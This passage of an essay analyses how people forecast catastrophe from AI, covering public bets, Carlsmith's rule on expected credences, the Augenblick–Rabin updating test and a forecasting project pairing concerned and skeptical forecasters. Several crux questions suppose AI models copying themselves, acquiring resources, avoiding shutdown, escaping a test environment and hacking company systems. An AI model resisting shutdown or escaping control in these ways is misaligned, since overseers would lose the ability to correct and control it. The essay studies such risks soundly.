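The bet between Caplan and Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, bears more directly on the larger dispute. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year through 2044, the world's economic output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Quadrupling in 20 years would take average growth of about 7 percent a year. Ignoring interest, the bet favors Karnofsky if the combined chance of the two outcomes is above one in six.

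The bet lets Karnofsky win on either of two conditions because he expects enormous change but can't decide whether it will be good or bad. If he wins, observers will have to check which condition was met to learn anything about catastrophe. Caplan himself is the judge, and he only has to find it "plausible" that one of the conditions was met. That wording favors Karnofsky, which partly makes up for letting one of the bettors decide.

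*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a bet made on X in August 2026 about whether US output per person, after inflation, will grow by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it will. The economist Benjamin Moll staked $40,000 that it won't, and Andrew Ho added $200,000 on the same side. At these odds, someone who thinks such growth has a 20 percent chance would expect to break even on either side.

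The stakes make this bet hard to dismiss as a bit of fun, unlike Caplan's $100 bet. But money would probably be worth less to the winners in a world whose economy had just grown by 15 percent, so people betting on growth should want better odds than their credence alone would require. The bet also doesn't separate people who are worried about AI from skeptics, because someone could expect explosive growth and welcome it, or expect AI to kill everyone before the growth figures come out.

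### What money can and cannot separate

In Econlib's *The most profound way I changed my mind* (2016), Caplan writes that he used to think people who bet were fools and now thinks "people who don't bet are knaves". A reader replied that this ignores risk aversion, since someone may be very confident in a belief and still dislike gambling. A commentator who predicts disaster every week but refuses every bet, at any odds and any stake, is probably saying more than he believes. But if he refuses to stake a month's salary, it may be because he can't afford to lose it.

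In an unpaid survey, a skeptic can answer "zero" to show contempt for the subject, and a concerned respondent can answer "99 percent" to sound the alarm. If wrong answers cost them money, both have a reason to report what they really think. Paying for accuracy can therefore shrink a gap between two groups without changing anyone's mind. Researchers could pay for accurate forecasts of next year's AI systems, but not for accurate forecasts of extinction.

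Bets are better at exposing insincerity than motivated reasoning. An executive who privately expects disaster will avoid a large bet that his product is safe, but one who has talked himself into believing it is safe will take the bet because he thinks the terms favor him.

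## Joe Carlsmith's test of his own expected changes of mind

Joe Carlsmith has tried a check that compares what a person believes now with what they expect to believe later, so unlike a bet, it needs no opponent or outcome. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he describes a pattern he had seen in other people and then in himself. A new AI model comes out, people who weren't worried about AI risk try it, and they become much more worried. That makes sense if the model surprised them, but if they already expected it to be about that good, they should have been more worried beforehand.

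### What Carlsmith noticed

Carlsmith first heard about AI risk at a picnic in 2013, and laughed. He came to think the argument was strong, but it never felt real to him. He pictured burning cities when he thought about nuclear war, but mostly failed when he tried to picture nanobots for AI. At the time he treated this lack of feeling as evidence that the argument might have a flaw.

Carlsmith came to trust his gut less about AI risk after he noticed himself reacting to things he had known were coming. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but part of him was still startled when they did. His clearest example concerns whether we live in a computer simulation, a question he spent some time on in 2022. A friend had remarked that intelligent agents on Earth would soon be living in simulations themselves. Months later, researchers put 25 AI characters into a simulated environment,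 where the characters organized a Valentine's Day party. Carlsmith felt himself take the simulation idea more seriously, although he would have given a very high probability to somebody running an experiment like this.

The 5 percent estimate that Herd compared with Soares's had a similar fault. It comes from Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first made public in April 2021, and is the chance he gave that misaligned AI systems would seek power and disempower humanity by 2070. He also gave a 65 percent chance that people would develop AI systems capable of this by then. Together, the two estimates imply a 7.7 percent chance of catastrophe if such systems are developed. He was therefore predicting that if he ever faced machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be about 92 percent confident that humanity would be fine. He realized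 that he would be much more frightened than that. In May 2022 he added a note raising the 5 percent estimate to more than 10 percent.

### The rule on expected credences

A person's credence today must equal the average of the credences she might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose a skeptic gives catastrophe a 1 percent chance. She thinks she would rise to 25 percent if she saw a very capable new model and drop to 0.5 percent if no such model arrived.

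Imagine 1,000 equally likely futures, with the model arriving in 500 of them. If 25 percent is the right credence after seeing it, a quarter of those futures, or 125, end in catastrophe. So do 0.5 percent of the other 500, or 2.5. That makes 127.5 catastrophes in 1,000 futures, and she should already be at almost 13 percent. To justify her 1 percent, she can allow only ten catastrophes, which means the model can arrive in only about 20 of the futures. In symbols, if p is her credence now, a her credence after seeing the model, b her credence without it, and q the chance that it arrives, then

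p = qa + (1 − q)b, so q = (p − b) ÷ (a − b).

Here q is 0.5 ÷ 24.5, or about 2 percent. If she thinks the model is about 50 percent likely, at least one of her numbers is wrong.

Carlsmith uses a bet to show how the inconsistency could lose someone money. Suppose a ticket pays $100 in a catastrophe and someone could collect. A man expects that he would put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent if GPT-6, which didn't exist when Carlsmith wrote, turned out to be "scary smart". He thinks the ticket would then be worth $20 to him, so he agrees to sell it for $30 if that happens. When GPT-6 does turn out to be scary smart, his estimate jumps to 50 percent, and he has to sell the ticket for $30 even though he now values it at $50.

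Because a credence can't fall below zero, the rule also limits how far one can expect it to rise. If someone at 5 percent thought there was a 60 percent chance of later being at 10, their average expected credence would be at least 6 percent, which is higher than their current one. In general, the chance that a credence will ever grow to x times its current size is at most 1 in x. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk from AI at one in five million, though he later called even that too generous and doubted that such estimates make sense. One percent is 50,000 times that estimate, so anyone who holds it should think they have at most a one in 50,000 chance of ever reaching 1 percent.

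The same arithmetic applies to people who are worried about AI risk. Suppose someone at 90 percent says that a convincing demonstration of control over advanced AI would bring them down to 60, and gives that demonstration a 50 percent chance. They would then have to rise to 120 percent if it never came, which is impossible. To be consistent, they can give the demonstration at most a 25 percent chance. Carlsmith also recalls hearing a worried person say, in 2018, that they would accept empirical arguments for being worried but only theoretical arguments for being reassured. Experiments could then raise that person's credence but never lower it, which breaks the rule.

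### Rises that a person can expect

You can follow the rule and still predict the direction in which you will probably change your mind, though people sometimes think otherwise. Carlsmith illustrates this with an example from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat and think there is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after the first mile will say so. A waterfall would have a 10 percent chance of killing you, so your credence in dying is 8 percent. There is an 80 percent chance that you will see no sign and go up to 10 percent, and a 20 percent chance that you will see it and drop to zero. You will probably become more worried, but your expected credence is still 8 percent, as the rule requires.

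A skeptic who expects human-level AI to arrive and probably be safe is in much the same position, and should expect to worry somewhat more as it gets closer. But that increase is limited. On Carlsmith's 2021 figures, becoming certain that the relevant systems were coming would have raised his estimate of the risk from 5 percent to 7.7 percent. To go above 10 percent, he needed either evidence he hadn't expected or a correction to a figure that had been wrong from the start.

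Carlsmith points out that in 2021 he should have put the chance of his estimate doubling below 50 percent. He isn't sure the evidence since then was really that worrying, and suggests that he may just have been wrong. The doubling proves very little by itself, since a consistent person at 5 percent can have almost an even chance of reaching 10 percent. Comparing the original estimate with the 65 percent and with how he expected to feel gave better evidence against it.

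### Testing a whole record of credences

Carlsmith's rule concerns what a person expects. A reader of his essay directed him to a related test that uses the record of a person's past credences. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, by the economists Augenblick and Rabin (2021), is the source of the test, which is based on the idea that someone who keeps changing her mind should, on average, be becoming more certain.

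They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in credence, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the credence. Uncertainty is highest at 50 percent, where it equals 0.25, and is zero when a person is certain. For a rational person, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If the question is eventually settled, uncertainty ends at zero, so the expected movement over the whole record is p(1 − p) at the starting credence.

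The proof takes one line of algebra. If a credence goes from p to p′, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

By the rule on expected credences, p′ equals p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero.

Take someone whose credence in catastrophe goes from 20 percent to 40, back to 20 and up to 40 again.

| Change | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
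|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 0.04 | −0.08 |
| 40% to 20% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 20% to 40% | 0.04 | −0.08 |
| Total | 0.12 | −0.08 |

The person has moved by 0.12 and their uncertainty has risen by 0.08, so movement exceeds the reduction in uncertainty by 0.20. If the question were then settled, the final jump would bring total movement to 0.28 (at 0 percent) or 0.48 (at 100 percent). Both are more than the 0.16 that someone starting at 20 percent should expect.

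### Why one record proves little

A rational person could produce this record fairly easily, even though it looks bad. The chance of going from 20 to 40 percent is at most one in two. Going from 40 to 20 means that credence in survival rises from 60 to 80, and the chance of that is at most three in four. Multiplying the maximum chances for the three steps gives 19 percent, so nearly one rational person in five could have this history if the news arrived in the right way.

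Honest records differ a lot even in very simple cases. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in the working version of their paper, consider someone who watches two coin tosses and estimates the chance that both will be heads, starting at 25 percent. If the first coin lands tails, she drops to zero and her total movement is 1/16. If it lands heads, she goes to 50 percent and then to 0 or 100, for a total of 5/16. The average is 3/16, which equals her starting uncertainty, but no single record has that total.

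Rejecting a single record as irrational, whatever its pattern, takes a very large amount of movement. For someone who starts at 20 percent, the formula in the working version gives a cutoff of about 2.2 if we want to wrongly reject a rational person's record no more than 5 percent of the time. At 0.04 per swing, reaching that cutoff takes more than 50 swings between 20 and 40 percent. The bound is deliberately cautious, but a better one would still require far more changes than most people publish. Too little movement is never enough to reject a single record, because some rational people get their evidence in tiny steps.

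The test becomes useful when someone averages many records. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 volunteers who had forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014 and could revise their probabilities as often as they liked. The volunteers' probabilities moved 20 percent more than their gains in certainty justified. Those who revised too much in the first half of a year also tended to do so in the second half, with a correlation of 0.23 overall and 0.71 among people who had made more forecasts than average. Excessive revision therefore seems to be a fairly stable trait, at least among people who forecast a lot. Prices on a large sports betting market moved only about 5 percent too much.

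### The missing test of AI forecasts

Nobody appears to have applied the test to published forecasts about AI. One obstacle is that many of these forecasts are dates. If a person expects human-level AI in 2050, then in 2035, then in 2045, those dates are expected values, and Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational person could produce any series of expected values, however much they swing. To test the person's forecasts, we would also need to know how uncertain they were about the date. A record of their probabilities for "human-level AI by 2035" would be enough.

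Estimates made at different times also have to be about the same claim. A commenter on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that a narrow definition of the risk makes the estimate smaller. Someone who gives 5 percent for a takeover by misaligned AI one year and 10 percent for "doom from AI" the next may not have changed their mind, because the second claim covers more outcomes.

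Carlsmith's estimate also moved very little. Augenblick and Rabin recommend their main test only when total movement across all the records is at least 3. Carlsmith's change from 5 to 10 percent contributes 0.0025, so it would take 1,200 changes like it. Collecting estimates from hundreds of people wouldn't fully solve this, because they would all be reacting to the same few model releases. People also tend to give round numbers, and in one of the paper's simulations, rounding a rational person's credences to the nearest 10 percent by itself created about 9 percent too much movement.

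Individuals could get around most of this by testing themselves on nearer-term questions. A person who starts at 50 percent on each of a dozen unrelated AI questions, and keeps revising until the questions are settled, can expect a total movement of 3. That is barely enough to use the test, and they would learn about their habits on those questions, not directly about their credence in catastrophe. But they would have a result in a few years, whereas they would have to wait until 2070 to find out how Carlsmith's original question turns out.

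### Inconsistency with and without a motive

The main attraction of Carlsmith's rule and the Augenblick–Rabin test is that people can use them without waiting for the outcome, which is true of few other checks on beliefs about extinction. Neither can show why a person is inconsistent, though. Carlsmith says that on some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others the whole argument strikes him as oddly specific. Grace suggested to him that people can only keep part of the evidence in mind at once. If he wrote down a number every morning, his estimates would probably move too much even if he didn't want either answer.

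Ordinary errors in judging evidence would have the same effect. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Daily headlines about AI provide a lot of weak evidence, and the views of someone who overreacts to each one will swing back and forth too much, whether the headlines are welcome or not.

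More seriously for our purposes, a motivated person can pass the test. Someone who never changes their credence gets a perfect score, because they have no movement and no fall in uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that a person who ignores some of the evidence can also pass, and ignoring unwelcome evidence is a classic form of motivated reasoning. A wish that distorts only the starting point is hard to catch too. In their simulations, people who should have started at 50 percent started at 60 and then updated correctly. With 100 records, the test flagged them 6 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for rational people. This is close to what Little's result would lead us to expect.

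The test is also better at catching people who swing back and forth than people who drift in one direction, and wishful thinking is more likely to cause drift. Augenblick and Rabin mention in a footnote that a different version might catch drift toward a particular answer, but the researcher would have to know which answer the person wants. Carlsmith's simple limit is more useful for a steady climb. Someone whose estimate has risen from 5 percent to 45 percent should have given that rise at most a one in nine chance when they were at 5 percent.

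### Which number to change

Suppose the skeptic at 1 percent admits that a capable model is as likely as not. The rule shows that her numbers are inconsistent, but not which of them to change. She could go up to 13 percent today. Or she could decide that 25 percent would be a panicked response to the model and that 1.5 percent would be right, which also brings the average to 1. People will prefer the first change if they want to believe in the danger and the second if they want to stay skeptics.

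Whether someone should already adopt a belief she expects to hold later depends on whether she trusts her later self. Carlsmith accepts that people sometimes shouldn't. For example, a man who is afraid of flying knows that his credence in a crash will rise sharply once he is on the plane, but he shouldn't raise it now. On AI, Carlsmith generally trusts his future self more, because that person will have seen more. He adds that if he would take future fear as a reason to worry now, he can't dismiss future calm as bias.

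His own career makes this harder. When Carlsmith (2025) moved from Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work, to the AI company Anthropic, he admitted in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that his financial position carried "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". If he becomes less worried about AI risk while working there, he may have learned something reassuring, or his stake in the company may have biased his judgment. He should adjust his views in advance for the first possibility but not the second, and he would have to judge by introspection how likely each is.

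The earlier rise from 5 percent has the same ambiguity. A reviewer of the 2021 report told him, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, that the number was "much too low". If such comments influenced him, he could have been learning from well-informed critics or conforming to the views of people he respected. His essay spends much more time on why gut feelings might understate the danger than on why a person surrounded by worried colleagues might overstate it. He does suspect that if the danger turns out to be imaginary, it will have been "a fantasy connected with our flaws".

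Another objection is that real people don't have a credence for every possible future, so it is unfair to judge them as if they did. Carlsmith half agrees. He imagines a person who, when pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato, says one in 10⁵⁰, then changes it to one in 10⁴⁰. On paper this is an absurdly large change of mind, but the person has only thought about a silly question for another second. People can also improve an estimate by thinking harder, without new evidence, as Carlsmith seems to have done with his 5 percent. He still thinks the rule is worth using for catastrophe from AI, where the numbers are less extreme and people have had years to think about them.

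He also warns against using the rule to defend an old number. A skeptic who sees something frightening might hold her new estimate down because she once thought she had only a one in a million chance of ever being this worried. But the old number may have been far too low. Christiano thought that wanting to stay consistent had made his Olympiad forecast worse, and a rule about consistency could easily become a respectable excuse for the same mistake. Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and moving to the better number.

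Before the next big model release, a person could use Carlsmith's check by writing down how likely the model is to reach some stated level of ability, and what their credence in catastrophe will be if it does and if it doesn't. If the average of those two credences, weighted by how likely each outcome is, doesn't match their credence today, they can look for the mistake before the model comes out. Fudging the numbers is harder in front of other people, and groups of concerned and skeptical forecasters have written down together what would change their minds.

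## Cruxes fixed in advance by concerned and skeptical forecasters

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 skeptics to work out together what would change their minds. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree beforehand on what evidence should change each person's mind.

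The skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, came from a tournament the institute had run in 2022, where each had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent. The concerned forecasters were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the project, recommended most of them. Existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

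The participants argued on a private forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each had a call with someone from the other group, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. The skeptics also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why AI might make this the most important century, and questioned AI risk experts in three sessions. The concerned participants had no comparable readings or sessions on the case for skepticism. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

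By the end of the project, the concerned forecasters' median credence had fallen from 25 to 20 percent, and the skeptics' median had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. But the skeptics' mean fell from 0.54 to 0.46 percent, so it is hard to say that they moved toward the concerned at all. Six of the concerned lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six explained that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously, which they could have learned from the news without taking part in the project.

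### How to score a crux

The participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on 37 questions. All but one of the questions would have an answer by about 2030. They spent roughly ten minutes on most questions and an hour on four. For each question, participants gave the chance that the answer would be yes and their credence in catastrophe if it was. The researchers then calculated what each participant's credence should be if the answer was no, using the rule on expected credences that Carlsmith applied to himself.

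A question can fail as a crux because the answer wouldn't matter or because the participant is already nearly sure of it. The project's measure, value of information (VOI), takes both into account. If U is an existential catastrophe and C is a yes answer, then

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U)),

where P(U|C) is the credence in catastrophe after a yes, and

D(a, b) = a log₁₀(a ÷ b) + (1 − a) log₁₀((1 − a) ÷ (1 − b)).

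D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence that Little also uses, and here it measures how far a credence has moved from b to a.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone with a 20 percent credence in catastrophe. She thinks there is a 35 percent chance that AI will show an ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and she would raise her credence to 28 percent if it did. She must then lower it to 15.7 percent if it doesn't. D is 0.00797 for the increase and 0.00267 for the decrease, so the question's VOI is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267, or about 0.0045.

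That number is hard to interpret by itself, so the researchers compare it with the score of a perfect question, one whose answer would let her know for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20 percent, a perfect question scores 0.217. Her question therefore scores about 2 percent of the maximum, roughly the same as the concerned group's best questions.

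The comparison is needed because a skeptic whose forecast is near zero has little uncertainty to remove. A move from 0.1 to 0.2 percent has only about a ninth of the D of a move from 15 to 18 percent, although Rosenberg and colleagues think the first is often more significant. Dividing each D by that forecaster's maximum D makes the first move the larger one.

A second measure, value of discrimination (VOD), is how much closer an answer is expected to bring two people's credences. The distance between their credences x and y is D(x, y) + D(y, x), and VOD is the current distance minus the expected distance after they learn the answer. If they disagree about the probability of a yes, the formula uses the geometric mean of their odds. A negative VOD means the answer is expected to push them further apart.

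### The best crux they found

The question that most reduced disagreement between the groups was whether, by the end of 2030, an evaluator would find that leading models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. The evaluator could be METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group. This question was the best crux on the list for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant.

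The project reports the figures for a typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If the evaluator finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
| Chance that it finds them | 15% | 31.5% | (compromise: 22.2%) |

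The distance between them under the formula is now 0.4928. It would be 0.696 after a yes and 0.401 after a no, and the average of these, weighted by the compromise probability, is 0.4665. The VOD is therefore about 0.026, a little over 5 percent of the current distance. Rosenberg and colleagues apply that percentage to the 22.7-point gap and report that it should narrow by 1.2 points. Averaging the gaps directly gives a narrowing of 1.0 points.

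Even this narrowing depends on whose forecast we use. Yael can't expect to become less worried on average, so Yael should expect the gap to stay almost the same. Blake thinks a no is more likely than Yael does, and so expects Yael to become less worried and the gap to shrink by 1.8 points. The compromise falls between these two expectations.

A question that would change both people's minds is sometimes called a double crux. Answering this one would still leave the two groups far apart. If the evaluator found the abilities, the median skeptic would go from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, still far below the concerned, and the median skeptic gave that finding only a 1 percent chance. Most of the expected convergence comes from the opposite result, after which the median concerned participant would drop to about 23 percent. But the researchers calculated that figure without directly asking the concerned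 what they would believe if nobody had found anything by 2030, so it is a weaker commitment than a direct answer would have been.

### Whether the groups understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The groups might not have engaged properly with each other's arguments. They might expect different things from AI in the next few years, or in the longer run. Or they might disagree about how the world works in ways that have little to do with AI.

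Poor engagement seems unlikely, given how many hours participants worked. In a final survey, they listed the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists mostly matched. Concerned participants knew that skeptics think extinction requires a series of unlikely steps, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. Skeptics knew that the concerned group points to rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment, and companies' incentives to be careless. Blake, writing as a concerned participant might, even complained about the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

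This is good evidence that both groups had listened, but it isn't an ideological Turing test, because the researchers compared the lists instead of having a panel of real believers try to pick out the impostors. Some participants on both sides still thought the other group misunderstood them.

A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics' version of the concerned case left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that survival would require many things to go right. Three skeptics named the opposite framing, that extinction would require many steps, as their biggest disagreement with the concerned group. Herd found the same two framings in Soares and Carlsmith. The omission may not mean much, since the report quotes only one concerned participant making the argument in the survey. But the skeptics might have been able to repeat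 every other argument for danger without trying out the framing that makes those arguments seem strong.

### What they expected by 2030

In the project, the two groups often disagreed both about what would happen in the next few years and about what those events would mean. If they had disagreed only about what would happen, that would explain the dispute, and they would converge as the events happened or failed to happen.

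| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, skeptics | Concerned credence in catastrophe if yes / if no | Skeptics' credence if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds the three dangerous abilities | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| The US requires testing of AI before deployment | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
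| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |

Each figure is a separate group median, so the numbers in a row don't describe any one person. The groups disagreed enormously about whether the US would require testing, but learning the answer would not change either group's median. They agreed that a theoretical solution to alignment was unlikely, but finding one would almost eliminate one group's fear and not change the other's.

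The skeptics thought success on the mathematics question more likely than the concerned participants did. The question covered the unsolved Millennium Prize problems, which are much harder than anything in the Olympiad bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Even a solution to one of them would barely affect the median skeptic's view, and would leave the median concerned participant slightly less worried than a failure would. Spectacular achievements therefore probably won't settle the argument about extinction.

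Participants did somewhat better with their own favorite questions. The best question for the median skeptic had 9.5 percent of the value of a perfect question, and the best for the median concerned participant had 5.3 percent. A concerned participant who put the risk at 25 percent would get about 5.3 percent from a question with a 20 percent chance of a yes, if a yes lowered their estimate to 6.2 percent and a no raised it to 29.7 percent.

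These low scores have less discouraging explanations. It may be too early in 2030 to learn much about 2100. Someone whose forecast is 0.1 percent also can't consistently give more than a 10 percent chance of ever going above 1 percent, so skeptics' expected changes were bound to be small. Finally, the researchers asked about one event at a time, and several surprises together might change people's forecasts much more than any one alone.

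### The next thousand years

The two groups' forecasts look much closer over a longer period. The median participant in each group gave about a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains of mental work. The concerned group put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 40 percent, and the skeptics put it at 30 percent. Severe harm included extinction, the loss of half the population, or a large drop in human well-being.

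| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Severe harm between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Severe harm between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these outcomes | 60% | 70% |

(These are also medians, so they needn't add up to 100.)

The groups' final odds of existential catastrophe by 2100 differ by a factor of about 200. Their odds of severe harm differ by a factor of about 6.5 by 2100, and by only 1.6 over a thousand years. Most of the apparent agreement therefore comes from counting lesser disasters, and the rest from allowing more time. The groups still disagree sharply about mass death this century. The concerned forecasters gave a 32 percent chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity before 2100, and the skeptics gave 1 percent.

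The groups also disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045. The skeptics' was 2450, and three of them answered "never". Skeptics argued that important tasks might still need people for a long time, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely.

These answers are evidence against the crudest accusation about skeptics, that they can't bear to think of AI as dangerous. Someone who needed to believe that AI was harmless would be unlikely to give a 30 percent chance of severe harm. But motivated reasoning could still affect when skeptics expect that harm, since a disaster in 2400 doesn't require anyone alive today to change jobs or give up a technology they like. Concerned forecasters expect nearly all of the danger to come this century, when their own work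 could help prevent it. Each group's timing is convenient for it, though both could have arrived at their dates honestly.

More discussion about how fast AI will transform the economy might not help much either. Only one question had a later deadline, and it was whether world output would grow by more than 15 percent in some year by 2070. The concerned group gave this a 43 percent chance and the skeptics 2 percent, and every skeptic gave it a lower chance than every concerned participant did. But of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would be a sign of greater danger, eight thought it would be a sign of less, and four thought it would be no sign either way. Some reasoned that for an economy to grow so quickly, people must have learned to control its AI systems.

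### Whose changes of mind would count

For the skeptics, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether the median superforecaster's estimate of AI risk would rise to 5 percent. If it did, the median skeptic's estimate would rise to 1 percent. For the concerned forecasters, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares, would halve their estimates. If they did, the median concerned forecaster's estimate would fall to 6 percent. Seven of the nine skeptics who considered the question about alignment researchers wouldn't change their estimates at all.

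The question of whether alignment researchers would become less worried was also the one most likely to widen the disagreement between the groups. In a typical pair, the forecast of Riley, who is concerned, would fall from 30 percent to 15 percent if the researchers became less worried and rise to 33.8 percent if they didn't. The forecast of Claire, a skeptic, would stay at one in a billion either way. Claire also gave the researchers only a 1 percent chance of becoming less worried, so the compromise forecast put most of the weight on the result that would make Riley more worried.

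This could be tribal loyalty, or it could be sensible. If people whose reasoning I trust change their minds, they have probably learned something that would change mine too. Rosenberg and colleagues think the sensible explanation is more likely than conformity, though they would need another study to separate the two. Honest people with different priors can also come to trust different experts, as the two readers of one report did.

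The two groups also trusted different kinds of argument. Skeptics tended to think that the world usually changes slowly and that long theoretical arguments rarely turn out to be right. Concerned forecasters pointed out that the arrival of humans had driven many large mammals extinct, and they doubted that past technologies were a good guide to AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics thought it was the claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would soon be gone, while concerned forecasters thought it was the claim that humans would go on living safely beside something smarter.

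A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested a way to test whether this is a difference in worldview. If concerned forecasters trust long theoretical arguments on most subjects, they may be wrong to, but they aren't necessarily biased. If they trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for a conclusion they are attached to. The same test would work on skeptics, who ought to be equally suspicious of a long theoretical argument that AI will be safe. Another commenter replied that concerned forecasters may have to rely on such arguments, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a skeptic can point to the past. Even so, we could ask both groups how much they trust such arguments in disputes where they have nothing at stake. Rosenberg and colleagues would like to see a similar study.

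### What the project can say about motives

Rosenberg and colleagues raise the possibility of motivated reasoning but don't claim to have found it. They observe that thoughtful people talked for a long time and converged very little. They ask how much of these people's beliefs came from explicit arguments, how much from worldviews they found hard to put into words, and how much from "other, potentially non-epistemic factors". They cite Kunda here, and elsewhere mention social incentives and personality. They didn't measure anyone's motives or try to change them.

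The lack of convergence is weak evidence of bias. The participants mostly exchanged arguments and learned few new facts about what AI would do, so even unbiased people would have had little reason to change their forecasts.

One commenter thought concerned forecasters were more likely to be biased, because they would be among the most important people in history if they were right about AI, whereas a superforecaster has little to lose by raising an estimate from 0.1 percent to 2 or 3 percent. This seems to understate what superforecasters have to lose. They had already recorded low estimates in the earlier tournament, and a twentyfold increase would mean admitting a large error in the one skill they are known for.

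The concerned forecasters were able to become less worried. One went from 60 percent to 30 despite wanting to believe in the danger. But the reason several of them gave was pleasant for them, because it meant that people had started listening to them.

### Scientists who work with their opponents

Adversarial collaborations are more common in psychology, where the opponents usually run an experiment together. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. About 34 percent said that someone had changed their beliefs, 24 percent said that nobody had, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer, such as that each theory held under different conditions.

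None of the 29 respondents thought the results favored the other side, and five complained that their opponents hadn't changed their minds enough. Isch and colleagues suggest several explanations. Most of the 87 people contacted didn't take part, and scholars whose theories did well may have been more willing to answer. Clear victories may also be rare. One arbiter thought that both sides had usually been exaggerating beforehand and neither deserved to win outright. Or motivated reasoning may persist even when people design the test with their opponents and agree to it in advance.

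The survey can't show which explanation is right, because it relied on people's memories of how their beliefs had changed. The AI project instead recorded everyone's credence at the beginning and the end. If any change counts, most of its participants changed their minds, which makes forecasters sound more flexible than scientists, but the size of the changes suggests otherwise. A repeat of the survey would need to ask for credences both before and after the experiment.

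Some of the scholars' advice would also suit the dispute about AI. They recommended a neutral arbiter whom both sides trust, and in one case the arbiter analyzed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which. Isch and colleagues add that when a theory's leading defenders refuse to take part, less committed supporters could represent it. A prominent AI skeptic, or someone well known for predicting catastrophe, would find it harder to concede than a colleague less publicly tied to the same view.

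### Holding people to what they wrote

A recorded crux is a useful check only if people later respond as they said they would, and there are already signs that they may not. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their credence, but during the project a few of them lowered their estimates substantially because of growing political attention to AI. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that this seems inconsistent. It may not be, since a change in the public mood can be a better reason for optimism than any single law. But if people can misjudge their own reactions that much within two months, we shouldn't rely heavily on their predictions of how they will react in 2030.

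Their answers could also depend on how long they thought. One question asked about two AI disasters, the second about ten times worse than the first. After ten minutes, the median concerned participant said this would raise their credence to 37 percent. After an hour, the median was 17 percent, lower than the group's starting point. Individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 percent.

The wording of the questions also leaves room for argument. If AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a company's computers, that alone wouldn't settle the question about dangerous abilities, because an evaluator has to conclude that leading models have all three. Another question asked whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it sought power, which could include hacking on its own initiative. The same incident might count there if the developer shut the system down,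 but it's less clear whether it would count if the developer only paused the system for a few weeks.

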